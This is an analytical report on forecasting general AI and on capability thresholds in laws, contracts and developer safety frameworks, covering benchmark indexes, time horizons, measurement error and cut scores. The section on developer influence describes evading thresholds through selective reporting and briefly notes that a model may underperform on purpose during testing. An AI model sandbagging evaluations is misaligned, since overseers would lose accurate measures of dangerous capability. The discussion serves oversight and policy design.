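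Definitions do not explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues find reassuring. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who answer surveys and bet on markets read about the same benchmark results.

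### Metaculus and its test batteries

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids arguments about definitions by listing tests. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked its users when a single system would be able to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to
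- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen in less than 100 hours of play

The betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* quoted an early Metaculus forecast of October 18, 2025, but that date passed without the criteria being met. By July 2025 the Metaculus median was May 2, 2027, and by that October it was October 17, 2027. The expected date had moved further away while AI models were improving quickly.

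The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was the main obstacle. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a February tally by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and business. He credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with passing the SAT and GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, which left only the game. This tally is generous, because the question requires one system to pass every test. A modern model has also probably seen more than ten SAT exams, which would exceed the question's limit on training data. The most likely reason for the delay is that no company has much to gain from teaching a language model a 1984 game under the question's conditions.

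The Metaculus forecast predicts when AI will achieve four test results, which makes it a poor guide to when AI will be general. A short set of tests works better for people than for machines, because people's abilities correlate. For machines, the date of each result also depends on whether anyone tries to achieve it.

A stricter Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to identify the machine using text, images and audio. It also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so an AI that could do all office work but had no such robot would not qualify. Copies of the page in Longterm Wiki show that the estimate moved from April 2033 on February 26, 2026, to September 2032 on March 15, a change of seven months in less than three weeks.

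An advantage of forecasting a single test is that people soon find out whether they were right. In the spring of 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel predicted the longest task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Ajeya Cotra of METR also made predictions on January 14, and already considered the ones about software engineering much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written for Planned Obsolescence the following month.

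### How well a general index predicts

An index of general capability is useful to forecasters if it predicts results that were not used to build it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested this with METR's time horizons. The researchers used about 60% of the models to fit a straight line between index score and the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked the line on the other 40%. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon.

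Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, had a negative R², so guessing the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate.

The test is less demanding than a real forecast. The researchers split the models at random, so both groups included old and new models, whereas a forecaster has only old ones. Capability and time horizons both rise over time, which inflates the correlation.

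The paper also gives an average R² of 0.71 for individual benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the index fits the scores used to calculate it, so they are not predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictions for later models are better evidence, but they needed five scores from each new model. Their method can therefore estimate an existing model's missing scores but cannot predict how next year's models will score.

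*Rosetta Stone* extends the trend of 0.55 units a year and forecasts that the best model will reach about 4.4 units by October 2028. It converts this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30. The paper's formula gives roughly 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours, so the paper seems to count weeks around the clock. Anyone who reads the forecast in working weeks will underestimate the time horizon about fourfold.

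That forecast has been fairly accurate in its first year. The same trend implies a time horizon of about 28 hours for September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and it can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If the two figures are comparable, progress was about two months ahead of the forecast.

### Detecting an acceleration

The forecast depends heavily on whether the trend is speeding up. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months, but results from recent models suggest about 3.5 months. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month requires a little over seven doublings, which would take more than four years at the old rate and about two at the new one.

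*Rosetta Stone* simulates AI progress to test how soon a change in pace could be detected. Its method fits two straight lines to the best models' scores, with a computer choosing where they meet, and reports an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. An eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long, while the size of the acceleration made little difference.

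The method's false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. Suppose that a real acceleration occurs in 20 of 100 periods, and that the method catches 18 of them. At the average rate, it will also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so only 18 of its roughly 48 alarms will be real. The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

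The 1.95-fold acceleration in the real data falls just short of the method's threshold. The acceleration's estimated date, April 2024, is also about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, though an estimate from so few models could easily be off by that much.

In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of the four measures, and separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted it best. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. This programming benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training has not focused on working under such restrictions. If so, the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work that developers have neglected.

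The industry's trend may also hide different trends within companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company may have sped up once, when it began large-scale training of reasoning models. If each company gets this benefit only once, forecasters have no reason to treat the two speedups as one continuing acceleration and expect a third.

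### Whether pretraining loss avoids the problems

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that involves neither benchmarks nor factor analysis. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the measure is pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2.

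OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Loss escapes several of the objections to intelligence tests. Nobody has to choose a list of abilities, infer a general factor or recruit a norm group, and the formula fixes the unit. But loss omits reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but considers this omission a serious drawback. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer,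 and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the company's comparison of loss with its own capability index:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, yet it scores below both o1 and o3 on the index. Loss therefore fails to rank finished models correctly, which is the minimum a forecaster needs. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A forecast based only on loss would have predicted little progress during years when METR's time horizons were doubling every few months.

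Equal changes in loss need not be equal changes in capability. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis compares loss to human reaction time because neither is linearly related to intelligence. Loss also has a floor, since no model can predict every word, and nobody knows how low it is. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 removes half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.7, but only a quarter if it is 0.5.

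Comparisons between models have a further problem that resembles a failure of invariance. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its published figures may not correct for this. Companies also measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their trends but not the numbers. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

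The sudden fall in loss may not be the start of a new trend. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once. If so, the average fall since 2022, roughly 0.05 a year, would be a better guide to the future than the recent fall of 0.156. A few more models should help settle the question, because a backlog of ideas eventually runs out.

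### Which objection affects which forecast

| Objection | Date for AGI | Date for a test result | Extended trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| g may have no single cause | No effect | No effect | Matters if conditions change |
| The factor may be unstable | Small effect | No effect | Serious |
| Tests may lack validity | Serious | Matters if the result stands for something broader | Serious for outcomes outside the tests |
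| People and models may not be comparable | Serious | Matters for tests scored against people | Small effect if models are compared only with one another |
| Tests contain cultural and value judgments | Serious | Small effect, because the test is fixed | Limits where the forecast applies |
| Scores lack equal units | No effect | No effect | Serious for claims about speed |

The dispute over cause matters when forecasters estimate how dates would change under different policies, as Sarma and colleagues want them to, because a correlation is not enough for this. For example, *Rosetta Stone* estimates that if companies stopped increasing training compute, better algorithms would still add about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 now. The plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5, so freezing training compute might almost stop progress or hardly slow it.

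An unstable factor would damage an index more directly. Suppose half of the benchmarks in an average rise by one unit a year and the other half don't rise at all. The average rises by 0.5 a year, but it would rise by 0.8 if four fifths of the benchmarks were improving. The mix hardly matters as long as benchmarks rise together. There is only weak evidence that they no longer do, though there are signs of specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, the index predicts scores that are too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

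Poor validity weakens the most forecasts, because people seldom care about a test score for its own sake. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic checks. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict a score of 80% when only about 40% of the fixes were good enough to use. That gap would affect any forecast of how much programming work AI will take over.

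Failures of measurement invariance matter most when a definition compares AI with people. The 2026 panel's definition requires a comparison with 90th-percentile professionals, but nobody has a representative sample of them for every occupation. The definition fixes the standard at 2025 performance, so the norm won't drift as people learn to work with AI. Measuring a trend among models requires no human sample, but old and new models must be comparable.

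The same definition shows how value judgments can change a forecast date. An AI that costs $60 an hour meets the panel's cost limit where equivalent workers cost at least $12 an hour, but not where they cost less. AGI could therefore arrive in Switzerland years before it arrived in India, unless the panel specified whose wages to use. Forecasts based on trends have a narrower version of this problem, because an index built mostly from English-language tests of mathematics and reasoning may be a poor measure of progress in Swahili.

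### Forecasting without equal units

Forecasters have a good reply to the objection about units. They need a measure that ranks models correctly and has had a stable relation to the outcome, but its units need not be equal. For example, a score of about 3.35 on the *Rosetta Stone* scale corresponds to a time horizon of one working week. Stretching the scale would also move that threshold, so every model would stay on the same side of it.

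Predicting when a model will cross the threshold requires a pattern to extend as well as a ranking of models. Suppose the best models' time horizons were one, two and four hours at six-month intervals. The next would be eight hours if the horizon doubles again, but six if it gains two hours again. A forecaster can choose between these patterns by checking which has predicted better in the past, without knowing whether each additional hour represents the same gain in capability. The objection about units therefore undermines claims that capability itself is accelerating, but not necessarily forecasts of when a score will reach a certain level.

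Reasoning models tested the other half of the reply, which relies on a stable past relation. The index continued to rank models sensibly, and one line between index scores and time horizons fitted both reasoning models and older ones. But the relation between loss and capability did not hold, and neither did the relation between the index and time. *Rosetta Stone* extended the trend as it stood in September 2024, a starting date deliberately chosen as the most difficult, and the resulting forecast was slightly too low over the following year. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

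Whether a forecast is only "slightly" wrong depends on the scale. Extending the earlier slope of 0.35 units a year, when the index was actually rising by 0.69, would have given a forecast 0.34 units too low after a year. That error looks minor on a chart of the index, but by the researchers' formula it means predicting a time horizon less than a third as long as the real one.

No one could have predicted from early 2024 scores that a new training method was about to change the trend. Forecasters can allow for such surprises by giving a range based on more than one slope. The researchers expected an increase of 1.65 units between October 2025 and October 2028. That increase would take 2.4 years at the faster of the two slopes and 4.7 years at the slower one.

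## Which objections weaken capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a law, contract or company policy requires some action. Someone has to decide whether a particular model has reached it, and a mistake can have more immediate effects than a wrong forecast of AI progress, which the forecaster can revise. Several laws use training compute or company revenue instead of measured ability.

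| Rule | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations of training compute, or a decision by the European Commission | Risk assessment, security and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, with the same revenue limit | Similar duties |
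| Developers' safety frameworks | Specific dangerous abilities | Stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, until April 2026 | AGI | Changes to payments and exclusive rights |
| Dario Amodei's proposed law | "Significantly greater capabilities" | A wait before the model can help improve its successors |

### Compute and revenue

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can calculate this total from the number of chips, their speed and the training time, without finding a general factor, recruiting a norm group or checking that a scale has equal units.

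The rule still needs predictive validity, because compute is useful here only if it predicts danger, which it does loosely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that better algorithms would keep raising the best models' scores even if training compute stopped growing, so models just below a fixed compute threshold become more capable every year. Specialised models can also stay below the threshold. Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA, took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train, yet its developers were worried enough about misuse to exclude the genomes of viruses that infect people and other complex organisms from its training data.

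The Act allows for such cases. The European Commission can add a model below the threshold after considering its benchmark results, autonomy and number of users, among other things. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception. Both decisions raise the problem of measuring general ability again, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition works like an IQ norm with other models as the norm group. As the best models improve, an older model could drop out of the definition without becoming less dangerous.

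The revenue limit in California's SB 53 measures whether a company can afford to comply, not what its model can do, so a small company with a dangerous model would escape most of the duties. Compute and revenue determine who has to test for danger. The law also requires large developers to set their own thresholds for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

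### Thresholds for specific dangers

OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework set one such threshold for biology. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds.

Most disputes about general intelligence don't affect these rules. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous whether or not its abilities correlate or it can remember a story for two days. *A Definition of AGI* distinguishes AGI from narrower systems that could start a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure, which could arrive first. GPT-5 scored only 57% on that definition. As a precaution, OpenAI still released its reasoning version in August 2025 with the safeguards for "High" biological capability, which a law that applied only to AGI would not have required.

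Capability thresholds depend heavily on construct validity and predictive validity. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of difficult questions about laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. This suggests that o3 could give expert advice, but the threshold concerns what a novice could do with that advice.

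A randomised trial reported by the research group Active Site in 2026 tested this more directly. In the trial, 153 novices had up to eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks, some with language models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. About 5% of those with language models and 7% of those with only the internet completed the main sequence of tasks. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit, and newer models may help more. But scoring twice as high as the experts on a written test did not guarantee that a model would greatly help novices in the laboratory.

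A regulator who relied on the written test would be inferring that because the model knows virology, it enables novices to do virology. Reynolds, whose work on chains of inference showed how such steps can fail, adds that AI makes the consequences worse. Companies build one tested model into many products, so a single unsupported inference can cause the same failure in all of them.

Cyber thresholds have an advantage because the test can closely resemble the harm. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network, evaluators don't need a theory of intelligence to conclude that it can do so. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, so ruling out a dangerous ability takes much more testing than confirming one.

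### Setting a cut score

Someone also has to decide which score counts as dangerous. Examiners of doctors and nurses often set pass marks with the Angoff method. A panel imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. If the estimates for five questions are 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%, they add up to a pass mark of 3 out of 5.

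A panel setting an AI threshold would have to imagine a model that is only just dangerous. Examiners have met many borderline doctors, but nobody has seen a range of models cause disasters of different sizes. The cut score will therefore depend more on judgment than it does in medical exams, and different panels may reasonably choose different scores.

Every score also contains error. Psychologists estimate the standard error, or typical size of the error, as:

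standard error = s × √(1 − reliability)

An IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of .93 has a standard error of measurement of about 4 points. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the US Supreme Court rejected a Florida rule that refused to consider further evidence of intellectual disability from any prisoner with an IQ score above 70. Freddie Lee Hall had scored 71, and the court held that the state could not ignore the test's margin of error when deciding whether he could be executed.

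AI thresholds need the same allowance. Suppose a rule requires safeguards at a score of 50, a model's true ability is 55, and the standard error is 5. The model will score below 50 if its result is more than one standard error too low. If errors follow a bell curve, this will happen to about one such model in six, and the rule won't require safeguards for it.

A regulator can add a safety margin by requiring action at a lower score, at the cost of more false alarms:

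| Score that requires action | Chance of missing a model with true ability 55 | Chance of flagging a model with true ability 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 45 | 2% | 50% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 84% |

The right margin depends on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a regulator should act whenever the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 1 in 20. With a standard error of 5 and no other information about the model, the regulator should act at a score of about 42 or higher.

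In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that the model had reached its threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out. Google DeepMind's framework uses early warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

### When the developer influences the score

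Safety margins and repeated tests protect well against random error but much less well against bias. Averaging four independent tests in the example would cut the standard error to 2.5 and the chance of missing the dangerous model from 16% to 2%. But if poor prompts lower every score by 5 points, the model will average 50, and half of the results will fall below the line however many times evaluators repeat the test.

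Developers can cause this kind of bias, deliberately or not. They want high scores to show customers, but a low score on a dangerous ability can save them the cost of safeguards. The reasoning setting and the surrounding software changed GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 by far more than random error plausibly could.

A developer can also choose which results to publish. Kearns cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that selective reporting had distorted the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard. Companies there wanted to raise their scores, but a company could use the same method to lower its score and avoid a safety rule. If it tested the dangerous model three times and reported only the lowest score, its chance of escaping the rule would rise from 16% to 40%.

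Outside testers can reduce the problem if they have full access to the model, choose their own prompts and publish every result. They still need to check whether the model is underperforming on purpose, which can happen even if the developer is honest.

Compute is harder to misreport than ability, but a company can keep its training just below the limit. California's law makes this harder by also counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

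### Thresholds for automated AI research

Developers also set thresholds for AI that can do AI research. These are less specific than the biological ones because research uses many abilities, and the danger comes from the speed of progress. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from 2025, set one threshold at two years of progress in a single year, based on the average rate from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was growth of roughly 1,000-fold in a year.

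In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report published with the model, Anthropic checked whether its models' scores on a general capability index like Epoch AI's had begun to rise faster. But it gave more weight to its staff's experience that the model could not replace its researchers.

A threshold based on how fast an index rises depends on the index having equal units. Without them, a company could reach twice the normal pace on one scale but not on another. METR estimated that Anthropic's index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which is close enough to 2 for the choice of scale to matter, although the estimate uses a different baseline from the 2025 threshold.

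The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes METR's finding as faster improvement with help from AI. A steeper index alone cannot establish that AI helped, since a new training method or more compute could also steepen it. Experiments that compare researchers' output with and without a model would be better evidence.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract

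For several years, OpenAI had a contract worth billions of dollars under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's charter defined AGI too vaguely to settle a dispute over so much money.

A 2023 agreement reportedly set the threshold for AGI at about $100 billion in profit, the maximum owed to OpenAI's earliest investors. This test doesn't require a list of human abilities, but a single extremely profitable product with a narrow range of skills could pass it.

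In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. After verification, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft's exclusive rights would end. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to want AGI declared early, and Microsoft had a reason to want it declared late. The panel's choice of definition could have decided the result, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that outsiders did not know which definition it would use.

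The companies changed the terms again on April 27, 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the new deal ends the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Four months later, Greg Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived, but the published payment terms no longer depended on AGI.

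The new terms replaced a disputed concept with dates and a payment limit, which both companies can check. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cautions that the public documents do not explain why the companies made the change or whether the expert panel still has a role.

### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed a new threshold based on general ability. He wants to prevent AI models from building their own successors, each better than the last, without human involvement or understanding. A law would therefore make companies wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

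The proposed law and Anthropic's own commitment have different triggers. The law would cover a model with "significantly greater capabilities", as quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Anthropic's commitment covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

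Anthropic's trigger requires only a ranking, so unequal units don't matter. Random error is a serious problem, because small advances also count. Suppose a new model is truly one point better than the old one, and each model's score has a standard error of 2 points. The new model will score lower than the old one 36% of the time.

The proposed law would ignore small advances, but someone would have to decide how large a "significant" one is and which abilities count. A model might be much better than its predecessor at programming and slightly worse at mathematics, so the verdict would depend on how much weight each ability gets. The strong general factor in benchmark scores makes this easier in practice. As long as most abilities rise together, reasonable indexes will usually all show a large advance, whatever causes the correlation. Their results are more likely to differ for specialised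 models and borderline cases. Since the aim is to slow automated research, a direct test of research ability would be a better trigger than a general index.

Comparing each model with the previous one could also create a loophole. Suppose the law requires a wait after a gain of 5 points, and the current model scores 150. A company could then train models that score 154, 158 and 162 without waiting. If the law instead compared each model with the last one that had completed a wait, the model scoring 158 would trigger a new wait.

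Estimates of the proposal's effect depend on such details. Lifland's model assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. On that assumption, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use a model from the AI Futures Project, so they do not independently confirm each other. If companies could avoid the rule by improving in small steps, the delays would be even shorter.

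Lifland sees more promise in limiting the compute that companies use for AI research. That would avoid most of the measurement problems, although someone would have to decide what counts as research.

### Who defines, certifies and revises AGI

Disputes about thresholds also concern who has the power to settle them. Aguilera Briones proposed a procedure in June 2026 called DAF-AGI, the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI. It does not define AGI. It rates other people's definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria, with no total score:

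| Definition | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| "Levels of AGI" | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
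| *On the Measure of Intelligence* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change it. Until the 2025 terms added the expert panel to the Microsoft contract, OpenAI reportedly decided alone whether it had built AGI, although it had a large financial interest in the answer.

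Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about countries that regulate AI using definitions written elsewhere. The 19 countries in a Latin American index produce about 6.6% of global output but receive about 1.12% of global AI investment, so they have little influence over which definitions become standard. Aguilera Briones does not want every country to write its own definition, but thinks each should be able to challenge an imported one, decide whether a system meets it and refuse later changes.

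Nobody has yet tested the framework independently, and no institution has used it. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and rated them alone, and acknowledges that nobody knows whether other people would give the same ratings. Aguilera Briones also works on national control of AI and admits a professional interest in the framework's adoption. The ratings are also easy to misread. *A Definition of AGI* rates highly for testability because psychologists have long experience of standardising tests, but that does not mean its tests are valid for machines or measure the same thing in machines and people.

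Its ratings should not be applied directly to safety thresholds either, because Aguilera Briones designed them for public yes-or-no verdicts and accepts that a rule meant to prevent harm can tolerate more false alarms. The audit is more widely useful. An audit of the 14-day wait, for example, would record that Anthropic wrote the rule, stands to lose from any delay and can change the number of days. It would also record any role for METR, which has agreed to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices.

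### When an imperfect threshold is better than none

Many useful rules draw a sharp line through something that changes gradually. Some 17-year-olds would vote more thoughtfully than some 30-year-olds, but a voting age of 18 is simpler and harder to abuse than an official judgment of each person's maturity. An AI threshold can also be useful even if it misclassifies some models.

Lifland makes a similar argument about Amodei's proposal to let governments block dangerous models. Given the state of the science, officials would have to make disputed judgments, and Lifland expects many problems. But if governments lacked this power, companies would make the same judgments about their own products, and they have more to gain from a favourable answer. The Straits Times connects Anthropic's choice of 14 days, rather than the 60 to 90 Amodei recommends, to such commercial pressure.

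How much error is acceptable depends on what the threshold triggers. A false alarm that leads to another week of testing does little harm, so compute is a reasonable trigger for tests and reports even though it is only loosely related to danger. Blocking a model entirely could deprive people of a useful medical or scientific tool, so it should require direct evidence of a specific danger. "AGI" would be a poor trigger for either purpose, because people dispute its definition and the label doesn't identify what the model might do.

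A threshold can still do harm if people treat a score below it as proof of safety. In the earlier example, a model that scores 49 is almost as likely to have an actual capability above the threshold as one that scores 51. A company that dropped its other precautions because of the lower score could be worse off than if it had never set a threshold.
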